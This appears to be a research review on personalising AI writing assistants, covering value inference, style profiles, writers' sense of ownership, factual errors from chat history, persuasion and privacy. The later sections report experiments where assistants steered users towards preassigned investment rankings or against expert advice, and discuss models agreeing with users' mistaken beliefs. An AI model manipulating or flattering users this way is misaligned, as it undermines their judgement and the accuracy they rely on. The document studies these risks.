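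They took 11 values, six of them moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They paired these with 20 preferences that people had rated as shallow, such as formal or informal forms of address. In the examples given to the model, the user's preferred value always came with the same surface feature. The test question then swapped the features. One case, about software for reviewing contracts, had this structure:

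| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks A) | Avoids harming people; adapts to the user | Corrects past errors; always works the same way |
| Test question | Avoids harming people; always works the same way | Corrects past errors; adapts to the user |

In the test, a model that has learned the value predicts A, and one that has learned the surface feature predicts B. The researchers gave each of nine models about 12,000 such questions, after 5, 20 or 40 examples. On average, the models chose the answer that matched the value 30% of the time, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

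More examples made no real difference, with a rate of 31% for the fewest and 30% for 20 or 40. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The rate varied more by value: it was about half for tradition and much lower for keeping promises and for self-improvement. In a smaller follow-up, asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. Telling them to put the user's underlying values before shallow preferences raised the rate only to 33%.

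The models did much better when the researchers named the value. When told that a user preferred one value to another, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. They also correctly identified which combination of value and feature each option represented 99% of the time, compared with 98% for people. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to infer the value behind a series of choices. That seems right, but neither check set the value against a surface feature the user had always chosen, so the models might still sometimes follow the feature even when the value is named.

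In the main test's examples, the value and the surface feature predict the user's choices equally well, and nothing in the data shows which one matters. A model that follows the feature has therefore made a bad assumption about what people care about, but it hasn't ignored any evidence. No one gave the main test to people, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%. In real choices, values and surface features are also rarely so perfectly correlated.

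The models in the test, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, date from 2024 and early 2025. There don't appear to be any published results for newer models, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how current models would do.

Suppose the vet uses a writing assistant and has always picked short drafts that turn down company money. The assistant must now choose between a short draft that accepts a sponsor and a long one that refuses. If it behaves like the models in the benchmark, it will usually make the mistake of offering her the short one.

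### Memory of events and general knowledge of the user

A longer history should contain more of the variety that distinguishes one value from another. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, tested this with Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark any reply that changes their mind, and over the years those marks record which arguments persuade each person.

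The test has 133 posts from 2023 and 2024 by 41 authors, who had 7,514 earlier conversations between them. For each post, a model has to rank the replies and put the one that changed the author's mind near the top. On average, there were about 47 other replies.

PRIME borrows a distinction from psychology. Episodic memory holds particular events, and here it means placing a few of the author's recent conversations in the prompt. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, in this case of what the author believes and prefers. The main version stores it in a LoRA adapter trained on that author's history. Averaging the paper's results over six models gives these figures:

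| What the model had | Right reply in the top three |
|---|---:|
| No data about the author | 39.0% |
| Episodic memory | 39.5% |
| Semantic memory | 44.1% |
| Both | 44.2% |
| Semantic memory and personalised reasoning | 45.7% |

In personalised reasoning, the model writes a summary of the author and reasons from it before answering. The model was trained only on examples of its own reasoning that reached the right answer. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning often lowered the scores, because it led the model towards a generally good reply instead of one that would suit the author.

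Much of the adapter's gain probably comes from having practised the ranking task itself on the author's old threads, so it is weak evidence that general knowledge of a person matters more than memory of events. When the researchers stored the general knowledge as a written summary instead, most of the advantage disappeared. On a combined ranking score, Llama 3.1 8B went from 26.6 without user data to at most 27.1 with a summary, but reached 31.2 with the adapter. With Qwen2.5-7B, the summaries made things slightly worse. The posts do reveal something about what persuades their authors, because another adapter that learned only to write the author's posts from their titles, with no information about which replies had won, still raised Llama's score by 3.2 points and Qwen's by 0.5.

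A swap test gives better evidence that the adapters capture something specific to each author. Zhang and colleagues replaced each author's data with another person's, and the scores fell. They fell most when the other person was most similar to the author, and partly recovered as similarity decreased. The researchers' explanation is that two people with similar posting histories may find very different replies convincing, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences. When the two people are very different, the borrowed data is barely relevant to the post, so the model relies on general knowledge.

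If that explanation holds, borrowing from similar users is riskier for opinions than for phrasing. For example, two vets may write similarly curt emails, but only one may be willing to speak for a pet-food company.

The test is limited because it measures which arguments persuade someone, not what they would write. The people it covers had each chosen to change their minds in public at least ten times before 2023. The persuasive replies were also nearly twice as long as the rest, which may help explain how a model with no user data scored 39%. No model tested had more than 14 billion parameters.

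### Letting people check what the system inferred

A written profile, unlike an adapter, lets the vet check what the system has inferred about her. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang et al., 2026) studied what happens when people check such profiles. ASPECT infers how someone communicates, such as how talkative or precise they are, not their values. But a person's judgement of themselves matters for both, and values are probably harder to observe than communication style.

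Twenty employees of one large organisation took part, each using 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats. ASPECT works in two steps:

1. OpenAI's o1 model searches the messages for examples of one trait at a time and quotes them.
2. It rates 92 statements from an established questionnaire, such as "I always have a lot to say", from 1 to 5, and gives a reason based on the quotes.

Participants rated themselves on the same statements, then saw their scores and ASPECT's with the evidence. The scores differed by 1.39 points on average and matched exactly 24% of the time. ASPECT consistently overrated people's precision, perhaps because they tidy up work messages before sending them.

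Participants agreed with ASPECT in 141 of 411 reviews of individual traits. They rejected its score in 142, settled on something in between in 42 and adopted its score in 31. The other 55 had no clear outcome. When participants disagreed with the system, they were far more likely to keep their own view than to adopt its score. Some did change their minds when shown evidence. One had said that they didn't often make people laugh, but accepted examples showing that they did.

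Many of ASPECT's errors would be just as likely when a system infers values. ASPECT mistook job duties for character, so a project manager who discussed risks came across as a worrier. A system might likewise mistake the practice's ban on sponsored talks for the vet's own principle. ASPECT also treated sarcasm as sincere and had no access to in-person conversations.

Some disagreements weren't errors. One participant accepted that their messages were well structured but said this was how they wanted to appear, not how they really were. A model writing as that person at work should probably keep the structure. The vet may likewise hold opinions about sponsors that she would never put in an email to organisers, so even a correctly inferred opinion may not belong there.

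Participants also ranked three responses to each of ten workplace situations without knowing how they had been made. Those based on the ASPECT profile came first 42.5% of the time, generic ones 32.5%, and those based on people's own ratings 25%. The difference between the two personalised versions may not be due to inference alone, because the ASPECT version also included examples of the person's behaviour, which the self-rated version lacked. ASPECT's lead over generic responses was small, and four of the twenty participants clearly preferred the generic ones. One said of a personalised response that "it is the wrong personal".

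### Inferring views or asking for them

Yun, Su and Wang (2026) compared the two approaches for values directly in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for several weeks with a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4, each sending it 159 messages on average. They also filled in a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values. A model then answered five questions, including one about the responsibilities of the wealthy, as each participant. The participants rated the answers without knowing what each was based on.

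| Basis for the answer | "Like me" rating, rescaled to 0–100% |
|---|---:|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| Their questionnaire | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of their values | 35% |

Inference did slightly better here, but the chats contained the person's stories and phrasing as well as their values, while the questionnaire supplied only 19 numbers. On the question about wealth, the questionnaire version scored a point higher. The score for random values also suggests that a reasonable-sounding answer can seem half right to almost anyone.

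However, when people compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one inferred by the model, fifteen of the twenty preferred their own. That isn't surprising, since it plotted what they had just said about themselves. But their complaints point to a real weakness in the inferred values, which Yun and colleagues found were based too heavily on whatever had come up in conversation. One participant pointed out that someone who talks mainly about their job will seem to be defined mainly by it.

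The best argument for inferring people's values is that they can't list all their views in advance and sometimes misjudge themselves. The inferred values can also be written out for people to inspect. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) had language models describe a person's values from examples of their ratings. These descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples and contained more useful information than demographic data. The paper leaves open whether people would feel well represented by their descriptions.

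If the vet's emails fit all three possible reasons equally well, no model can infer which one is hers, but she could say in one sentence if asked. The Deep Value Benchmark results also support asking, since models that failed to infer a value could nearly always recognise it in an option once someone had named it.

The questionnaires in these studies are a weak way to learn what a user thinks about a specific topic, because they cover traits and values in general. An assistant couldn't tell what the vet thinks about pet food from her high score for independence. It could find out by asking her about the email at hand, but if it did this every time, answering might take her as much effort as writing the emails herself.

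A sensible compromise is for the assistant to ask about someone's views only when the likely readings of them would lead to different drafts. If another pet-food company invites the vet to speak, all three reasons lead to a refusal, so the assistant can write one without asking. If a drug company invites her, it should first ask, "Do you object to pet-food companies in particular, or to any company whose products you recommend?" It can then save her answer, in her own words, in her profile, where she can change it later. None of these studies tested such questions, so we don't know how often people would put up with them.

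## How writers and readers judge personalised drafts

A good style score doesn't show whether the vet would be happy to send a draft, or whether the recipient would think it sounded odd. Researchers have mostly put such questions to writers, much less often to readers, and hardly ever to readers who know the writer.

### Editing a model's draft

The editing study by Baumler and colleagues used drafts with no personalisation, so it shows how much of their style writers can restore by hand. Each of the 81 participants picked six kinds of writing in which their style mattered to them. They wrote two of the six texts alone and, for each of the others, spent at least two minutes editing a draft of about 150 words by OpenAI's o4-mini.

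The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, s, a measure of how widely the scores vary:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.55 means the average score in one group is higher than 71% of the scores in the other.

Participants' editing made the drafts more similar to their unaided writing (g = 0.55) and less similar to other text by the language model (g = −0.41), as measured with LUAR, the authorship model. The drafts moved towards each participant's own style more than towards other people's, so participants did more than make them sound generally human. But the edited drafts were still much closer to the language model's style than to the participants' own (g = 1.43).

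The participants themselves, however, thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone did (g = 0.01). For future writing of this kind, 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft, 20 would rather write alone and 3 would use the draft unedited. The last figure is probably too low, because the researchers had excluded anyone who never edited a draft. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to the drafts' lack of originality than the others did, but the two groups cared equally about style.

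The edits varied widely. One person changed an apology letter to British spelling and admitted to causing "a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" Pangram's estimate of the likelihood that a machine had written the letter fell from almost 1 to almost 0. Another person changed about 9% of the words in some wedding vows, but Pangram's estimate stayed the same and the vows were no closer to the writer's own style. Unusual punctuation and apparent typing errors also made texts more like the writer's unaided work, so a tool that corrects them may remove part of that style.

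### Should the measure or the writer decide?

Participants' ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). Baumler and colleagues suggest that this may be because people look for well-known signs of machine writing, such as dashes and the word "delve", and overlook the rest. A fluent draft may also make it harder for writers to remember how they would have put things themselves. Participants knew which texts they had just worked on and may have judged them generously.

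The other possible reason is that LUAR picks up features that the writers don't care about. It also makes many mistakes. When the researchers gave it one unaided text and asked it to find another by the same person among 81 candidates, it ranked the right one first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. It had only two samples of each person's writing, and these came from different tasks, so texts by someone who writes vows and apologies differently would have been harder to match.

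Which judgement should count depends on the question. The vet's own opinion settles whether she is willing to sign an email. Baumler and colleagues worry that a tool that pointed out leftover traces of the model could end up defining for people what it means to sound like themselves. The vet's opinion is weaker evidence of whether a colleague would believe she wrote the email, because she isn't the person who has to be convinced. LUAR is only a proxy for that colleague's judgement. This study had no readers, and a better test would show edited and unaided texts to people who know the writer.

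An individual writer also can't judge how much their text resembles everyone else's. The edited texts by different people were much more alike than the unaided ones (g = 1.42). A guest at many weddings could notice that the vows sound similar, even though each couple may be content with their own.

### Personalised suggestions and the sense of ownership

Writers can approve of a text without feeling that it is theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested whether personalisation changes psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. The 176 participants each wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with help from "Emma", an AI assistant presented as a style and tone coach. When participants asked for help, GPT-4o offered one sentence, which they could accept or ignore. For half of them, the prompt also listed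 five features of their style, which GPT-4o had extracted from a sample of their writing.

After each task, participants rated their ownership of the text, their responsibility for it, and their personal and emotional connection to it. Averaging the paper's figures over the three task orders gives these scores out of 7:

| Task | Not personalised | Personalised | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
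| Email, no AI | 5.59 | 5.70 | 0.10 |
| Proposal, AI suggestions | 4.44 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Cover letter, "Emma" | 4.35 | 5.22 | 0.87 |

People found texts easier to write with AI, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, but felt less ownership of them. Personalisation reduced this loss. The paper reports an effect of 0.43 points, but this is an average over all three tasks, including the email, which everyone wrote without AI. Most of the benefit was in the cover letter. Without personalisation, people's sense of ownership was 1.24 points lower for the letter than for the email, compared with 0.48 points lower with personalisation.

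Emma, the coach, appeared only in the cover letter task, so the experiment can't separate the coach's effect from the effect of the kind of text. The coach may have mattered little, since Emma's prompt, like the ordinary one, was for the next sentence, and without personalisation the letter scored no higher than the proposal. A cover letter is about its writer, so a phrase in the wrong voice may simply be more jarring there than in a proposal.

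It is also unclear how much the gain depended on style. One personalised suggestion was "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact", and an unpersonalised one offered to "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". A reader who didn't know the writers would struggle to tell which suggestion was personalised. Only the personalised group had provided a writing sample, and doing so may have made the suggestions feel more like their own. Researchers could test this by secretly giving some people suggestions based on a stranger's sample.

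### When personalised help lowers ownership

In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect. They had 46 people read two newspaper articles that took opposing sides on a topic such as vaping or social media, then write an essay arguing for one side. GPT-4.1 supplied passages on request. For 24 participants it drew only on the parts of the articles they had highlighted, and for the other 22 on the full articles. Everyone knew which system they had.

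| Average | Full articles | Highlights only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| AI passages accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Share of the essay left as the AI wrote it | 71% | 92% |
| Number of edits | 1,847 | 588 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 5.38 | 4.39 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 4.80 | 3.72 |

The people with the personalised system highlighted nearly half of what they read, apparently to give the AI enough material, which Qin and colleagues call "feeding the AI". Within that group, those who highlighted more felt less ownership of their essays (r = −0.45), although a correlation among 24 people is weak evidence that one caused the other.

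One experiment personalised text using a description of the person's writing style, and the other used highlights, which only show which facts and arguments the person might want to include. The highlights don't seem to have made the text feel more personal, since the two groups gave similar ratings for how well the AI's output matched their own ideas.

The two experiments also differed in how much AI text people used, though personalisation increased it in both. Zhang and colleagues limited each suggestion to one sentence, so AI text made up only about 30% of the assisted drafts, and personalisation added about five percentage points. Qin and colleagues allowed longer passages. The AI wrote most of the essay even without personalisation, and with personalisation the participants' own words made up less than a tenth of it.

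My reading of the numbers would be too neat if it stopped there, because no experiment has varied style and length separately.

Matching a writer's style may well make a text feel more like their own, while relying more on the AI makes it feel less so. If so, the writer's sense of ownership depends on how much the tool writes at a time. An assistant that drafts the vet's whole email in her style would combine the style matching of one experiment with the large share of AI text in the other, and neither result predicts how she would feel about the email.

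### Letting writers edit the style description

A tool can also involve writers by letting them correct its description of their style, as the editor *GhostWriter* does (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024). After every 100 new characters, a language model describes the document's tone, voice, word choice, and sentence and paragraph structure. The software replaces the old description with the new one only if the model rates the difference between them above 3 out of 10.

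The writer can edit the description directly, lock it or restore an earlier version. The vet could change "no greeting" to "no greeting, except to owners". Writers can also mark passages they like or dislike and explain why. GhostWriter kept only one style at a time, and several participants asked for more.

The participants were 18 employees of a large technology company. In one session they rewrote a travel article in a client's style, and in another they wrote a story in the style of a sample they had brought. The style description changed nearly seven times per task, and about half of those changes were automatic. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants gave average ratings of 4.17 for whether the system was learning from them and 4.00 for their control over the experience, but only 3.44 for ownership, the lowest score.

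One participant said, "I feel like I architected it, but I didn't build it." Another was happy to put their name on the text because they had written the prompt. The study had no comparison group, and people are unlikely to feel much ownership of text they write in a client's style, whatever tool they use. But the ratings suggest that people can feel in control of a system without feeling that they wrote its output. Some participants also found it hard to put a style into words, which limits how much an editable description can help.

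### What professional writers mean by authenticity

For *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), Hwang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 19 professional writers after each had written two passages of about 200 words with GPT-4. For one passage, the prompt included a sample of the writer's work. The researchers told the writers about this difference only afterwards.

Most of the writers preferred the personalised version. One compared it to working with a partner who gives you energy. But the writers requested and accepted suggestions about equally often with both versions. Many believed they had contributed more without personalisation, because they had to correct more of what the model wrote. Some of the experienced writers worried that beginners would accept too much from a personalised tool before developing their own voice.

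Most of the writers judged authenticity more by where a text came from than by how it sounded. They asked whether it came from their own experience and whether they could stand behind it. Most would accept AI-assisted work as authentic if the writer had decided what went into it. By that standard, a perfect imitation of the vet's style would not be authentic if she sent it without thinking about what it said. Many of the writers wanted help with research before writing or feedback afterwards, rather than a tool that wrote for them.

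People can feel that they don't fully own AI-generated text and still be reluctant to name the AI publicly as a co-author. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work on this "AI ghostwriter effect".

### What readers noticed

Hwang and colleagues also showed work by six of the writers to 30 keen readers recruited on Reddit. Each reader saw three passages by one writer: one written alone, one with the personalised tool and one with the unpersonalised tool. The researchers excluded seven other readers whose survey answers seemed to come from a chatbot.

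Readers liked and enjoyed the three kinds of passage about equally. The researchers told them that some of the passages involved AI and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each was to be the work of a person alone. The solo passages averaged 3.73, the personalised ones 3.00 and the unpersonalised ones 3.09. Readers therefore had some sense of which passages involved AI, although the paper's abstract says that they could not distinguish AI-assisted work from solo work. They couldn't reliably point to the sentences the AI had supplied.

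Personalisation made no measurable difference to readers. Once they knew which passage the author had written alone, they compared the others with it and rated how well each preserved the author's voice. They gave the personalised passages 3.30 and the unpersonalised ones 3.37.

The comparison with solo work wasn't quite fair. The writers had chosen the solo passages to represent their work, whereas they wrote the AI-assisted ones in 20 to 25 minutes with an unfamiliar tool. Readers may have noticed the solo passages' extra polish rather than the absence of AI. They also didn't know the writers and had only one short sample from which to judge a voice.

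These readers thought rather well of writers who used AI. Hwang and colleagues contrast this with studies of personal messages, in which people tended to react badly when they learned that the sender had used AI. Someone reading a story for pleasure can judge it on its quality, but someone whose dog has died may care whether the vet wrote the condolence letter herself.

### When the generated text is someone's voice

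For some people, generated text also takes the place of speech. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tobias Weinberg, who has a speech impairment, personalised the app he uses to talk. He types on his phone and shows people the screen. He recorded 19,764 of his messages over seven months, and the team used them to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini for about $120. For the next three months, the app suggested how to finish his sentences.

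He accepted all or part of a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, and most often took just one word. The suggestions helped most when he was explaining something familiar. When he typed "knish is", the model added "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes", using "basically" and "stuff" as he would have. It also switched between English and Argentine Spanish much as he does. It was little use when he helped a friend fix code, and he rejected all 130 suggestions at the airport.

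In his diary, Weinberg rated his control over how the app represented his voice at an average of 3.94 out of 5. But while describing a study, he accepted "and later analyzed the themes in the responses" because it was accurate, though he hadn't intended to say it. He also noticed that the suggestions tended to steer conversations towards his usual subjects.

Recording his messages changed how Weinberg talked. Within two weeks he was avoiding swear words and dark jokes, partly because he didn't want the model to learn them. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then filtered out another 269 messages because he didn't trust the model to swear at the right moment. The model therefore learned from messages that were politer than his usual ones. The same could happen to anyone who knows that a system is learning from their messages, and a style score based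 on those messages wouldn't reveal the change.

This is one person's experience with a system he helped to design, but unlike the larger studies, it includes the reactions of people who knew Weinberg well. They often read his screen while he typed, so they saw suggestions he hadn't accepted and sometimes took them for his own words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me," although it was nearly always Weinberg.

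## Effects on accuracy, judgement and privacy

Personal data can make an answer wrong, which is more serious than distracting the user with an unwanted mention of their job. Suppose a vet has spent weeks asking an assistant about dogs, then asks how many chromosomes a cat has. The answer is 38, but a model with all those conversations in its prompt might say 78, the number for a dog.

### Factual errors caused by user history

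Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, attribute an error to personalisation if the model answers correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it. Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions for 500 users with long chat histories. Half the questions are about the user and need the history. The other half test general knowledge, and software selected them because they resembled the user's conversations but could not be answered from them. The benchmark therefore measures how models perform with misleading histories, not how often ordinary users would encounter these errors.

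The models coped badly. These are the percentages of correct answers, according to an LLM judge, when the prompt included retrieved parts of the history:

| Model | General knowledge | General knowledge, corrected | About the user | About the user, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 80.4 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4 | 79.2 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.0 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 36.0 |

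Accuracy on general knowledge also fell as the prompt included more of the chat history. The instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history" probably caused part of the drop, because a model following it would look for answers in past conversations even when they were unrelated to the question. The models are small and date from 2024, so the effect may be quite different in current assistants.

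The correction, called FPPS, works on the model's activations. It first has to find the layer where the history matters most:

1. The model reads each question with the history and without it, followed both times by the same generated answer.
2. At every layer, the software calculates how probable the tokens of the *correct* answer are, given the activations at that point.
3. It converts these probabilities into a perplexity, which is low when the model expects the correct answer and high when that answer would surprise it.
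4. It ranks the layers by how much the history changes the perplexity.

For a correct answer of T tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_T$, the perplexity and the relative change at layer ℓ are

$$\text{PPL}_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right) \qquad \Delta_\ell = \frac{|\text{PPL}_\ell^{\text{with}} - \text{PPL}_\ell^{\text{without}}|}{\text{PPL}_\ell^{\text{with}}}$$

Suppose the correct answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 without the history, so the perplexity is 2. If the history lowers the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.4, the perplexity rises to 5 and Δ is 3/5 = 0.6. Sun and colleagues ranked the layers separately on questions where the history made the answer worse and questions where it helped, then combined the rankings. They chose layer 25 for Llama, 24 for the smaller Qwen and 43 for the larger Qwen, all in the upper part of each model.

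At that layer, a simple classifier estimates the risk that the history is distorting the answer. If the risk is high, the software subtracts the whole change that the history made to the activations. If h(x, u) is the activations with the history and h(x) without it, then

$$h(x, u) - [h(x, u) - h(x)] = h(x)$$

so from that layer on, the model continues as if it had never seen the history. If the risk is low, the software only nudges the activations with a steering vector. Nudging alone did much less. It raised Llama's accuracy on general knowledge from 8.8% to 31.2% and the Qwen models' by about three points.

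Most of the recovery therefore comes from deciding when to ignore the history. A developer might get the same benefit by classifying the question first and leaving the history out of the prompt when it isn't needed, but the main comparison doesn't test this. It also leaves out scores for the models without any history, so it doesn't show whether 80% is a full recovery.

The classifier's task may also have been easier than detecting distortion. It was trained on questions about users and encyclopedia-style questions, and could have learned only to tell the two apart. Some questions are both, such as the vet's "Which of the sedatives I stock is safest for an old cat?"

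Sun and colleagues also tested whether such errors spread to learners, using small language models as pupils, larger ones as teachers and no human participants. Pupils with personalised teachers were on average 10.5% less accurate afterwards than those with ordinary teachers, and FPPS recovered about seven points of this. But the ordinary teachers were told to explain step by step for a beginner, while the personalised ones were told to answer concisely from the chat history. This difference could account for much of the gap.

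### Five days of personalised advice

A factually correct answer can still influence someone's judgement. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. A total of 992 participants finished the study and passed the attention checks. One group's assistant received summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's received a description of the participant based on an earlier survey, and a third's had no personal data.

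Participants in both personalised groups noticed the personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant each day, and found it more competent and useful, at much the same rate. The groups did not differ detectably in how creepy they found the assistant or how much they regretted sharing information. In a final task, neither personalised group accepted more of the AI's impossible suggestions for using a household object than the third group did.

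Memory may have led people to reveal more. Personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.25 a day with memory and 0.16 a day without personal data, although people with the memory-based assistant didn't rate their conversations as more intimate. The result was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of disclosures (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

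On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take the assistant's advice than the group without personalisation, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant feels presumptuous when it seems to know someone too soon. That can't easily explain the memory group's result, because its assistant had no memories yet. The wording of the prompt is a more likely cause, since only the personalised groups' assistants had instructions on how to personalise. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than that of the group without personalisation.

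After the five days, people who had used the memory-based or the unpersonalised assistant were less comfortable asking other humans for advice than before. The survey group showed no such fall, and was significantly more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation. The researchers' explanation, which they didn't test, is that an assistant working from survey answers seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend.

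### Personal arguments and personal style

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated the style of advice from its use of personal facts. They asked 240 Americans with experience of the stock market to rank three anonymised drug companies as investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The assistant argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's view. All three companies were reasonable choices, so no single ranking was correct.

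For half the participants, the assistant adapted its tone, punctuation and reply length to their personality. For another half, chosen independently of the first, it tied its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values. Neither change altered the evidence about the companies.

| Average result | Generic style | Personal style | Generic arguments | Personal arguments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
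| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in likelihood of investing, towards the AI's view | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personal arguments roughly doubled the odds of a larger shift towards the AI's ranking, measured as the total number of places the three companies moved closer to their positions in that ranking. The effect of personal style on whether people changed their ranking was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

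Personal arguments had no detectable effect on ratings of the assistant's intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness or advice, so an AI company that relied on user ratings would miss their influence. But the arguments also had no effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company. They may mostly have changed choices between companies that people already rated similarly, which matters less than persuading someone to buy a share they had no interest in.

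People whose initial rankings differed most from the AI's moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had the most room to move, but they were less inclined to think it was right. Less experienced investors felt more influenced and also moved more, though the difference in movement was not statistically significant after correction.

### Why the experiments disagree

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that personal framing made an assistant less persuasive. The 407 British participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, for which experts recommended setting aside a risk budget. They decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and decided again.

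Some participants got explanations that explicitly mentioned their work, studies or hobbies and then drew analogies from them. Some got a warm assistant that used greetings, praise and emojis. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The neutral assistant with no personal references persuaded people most. Adding either personal references or warmth alone made the fall in confidence about 7 points smaller, but the assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Neither personal references nor warmth detectably changed people's decisions or their trust in the assistant. In every version, 38% to 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it.

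The personal facts were relevant to the question in one experiment, but in the other they were used for analogies. Someone's income and age affect how much investment risk they should take, so mentioning them could strengthen the argument. Comparing a flood budget to watering plants gives a keen gardener no more information about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such analogies may dilute the argument, and the analogies made the answers about 21 words longer. The overt personal references may also have looked like a sales technique.

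That explanation fits both results, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it. One concerned a personal investment and the other a city's budget. Their effects also differed, as personal arguments changed rankings but not investment ratings, while the analogies changed confidence in the experts but not votes.

The experiments consistently found that personal framing didn't make people trust the assistant more, and that the assistant had plenty of influence without it. Among people who got neither personal style nor personal arguments, 26.7% changed their ranking of the companies. Without an unpersonalised comparison group, researchers could easily credit personalisation with persuasion that any fluent assistant would achieve.

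Rahman and colleagues propose that assistants show users what they are arguing for and which personal data they are using, and give users control over it. They also recommend testing changes in decisions as well as ratings. Their results give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since people noticed the personal arguments and felt more influenced, but still changed their decisions. However, participants reported this only after deciding and did not know that the ranking had been assigned in advance, so a warning before the conversation might work better.

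### Suiting someone and agreeing with them

In both persuasion experiments, the model adapted how it presented a position that the user might well reject, so neither tested an assistant that tells people what they want to hear. The model argued for a fixed ranking in one experiment and had no information about what the participant had decided in the other.

The difference between suiting a user and agreeing with her matters when the vet asks whether she can give two drugs together and adds that she has always done so. An answer can suit her by giving the doses without explaining what a sedative is, but it merely agrees with her if it calls the combination safe because she seems to think it is. She might like both answers, and a system trained on her reactions would have trouble distinguishing which quality she had liked.

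*Personalization Meets Safety*, a review of the risks by Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), warns that training on preferences may lead models to put agreeing with users above accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues point out that personal data could make this worse, because a model that knows someone's outlook can agree with it more precisely. They cite experiments in which advice that agreed with people made them less inclined to be considerate in a conflict.

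Sun and colleagues chose factual questions that resembled a user's conversations, not questions on which the user held a mistaken belief, so they did not directly test FPPS as a remedy. A direct test would give the model two users with the same expertise and opposite beliefs about the drugs. The model could adapt the level of detail to the user, but it should give both the same verdict on safety.

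Some conclusions should depend on the person. A dose that is safe for one patient may harm another, and Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation in seven sensitive areas where personal context improved models' safety scores by 43.2%. Removing all personal data would prevent some bad answers but cause others. When a vet asks about a dose, the model should adjust its answer to the patient, but it should not change its account of the pharmacology to match the vet's opinion.

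### Sensitive inferences and lasting records

A system can also infer things that a user never disclosed. If the vet asks which anaesthetic gases are risky to work around and then wants help requesting lighter duties, a model might infer that she is pregnant. Rules against storing health information, such as Claude's default, may stop the system from saving that she is pregnant, but it could still infer this from the two harmless-looking requests.

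Luo and colleagues distinguish this from over-exposure, in which stored information leaks directly, for example when someone links details in a profile to another database. Attackers may also be able to tell from the model's responses whether a particular text was in a prompt or in the training data.

Software on the user's side can anonymise a prompt by replacing names and other identifying details before it goes to the company that runs the model, then restoring them in the reply. This works better for a question about a drug than for a request to imitate someone's writing, because writing samples can identify their author even without a name. Rewriting the samples to hide the author's style would remove what the model needs to imitate.

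Differential privacy offers a more formal guarantee. It adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. For a training procedure T, two collections D and D′ that differ by one email, and any set S of possible trained models,

$$P(T(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(T(D') \in S)$$

With ε = 0.1, including a particular email can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. An adapter could then learn from hundreds of emails that the vet is blunt without revealing the one about her health. The guarantee would have to apply to each email separately, because an adapter that hid the effect of all her emails together would have learned nothing about her. Luo and colleagues report that the noise often makes personalisation worse, and regard the problem as unsolved.

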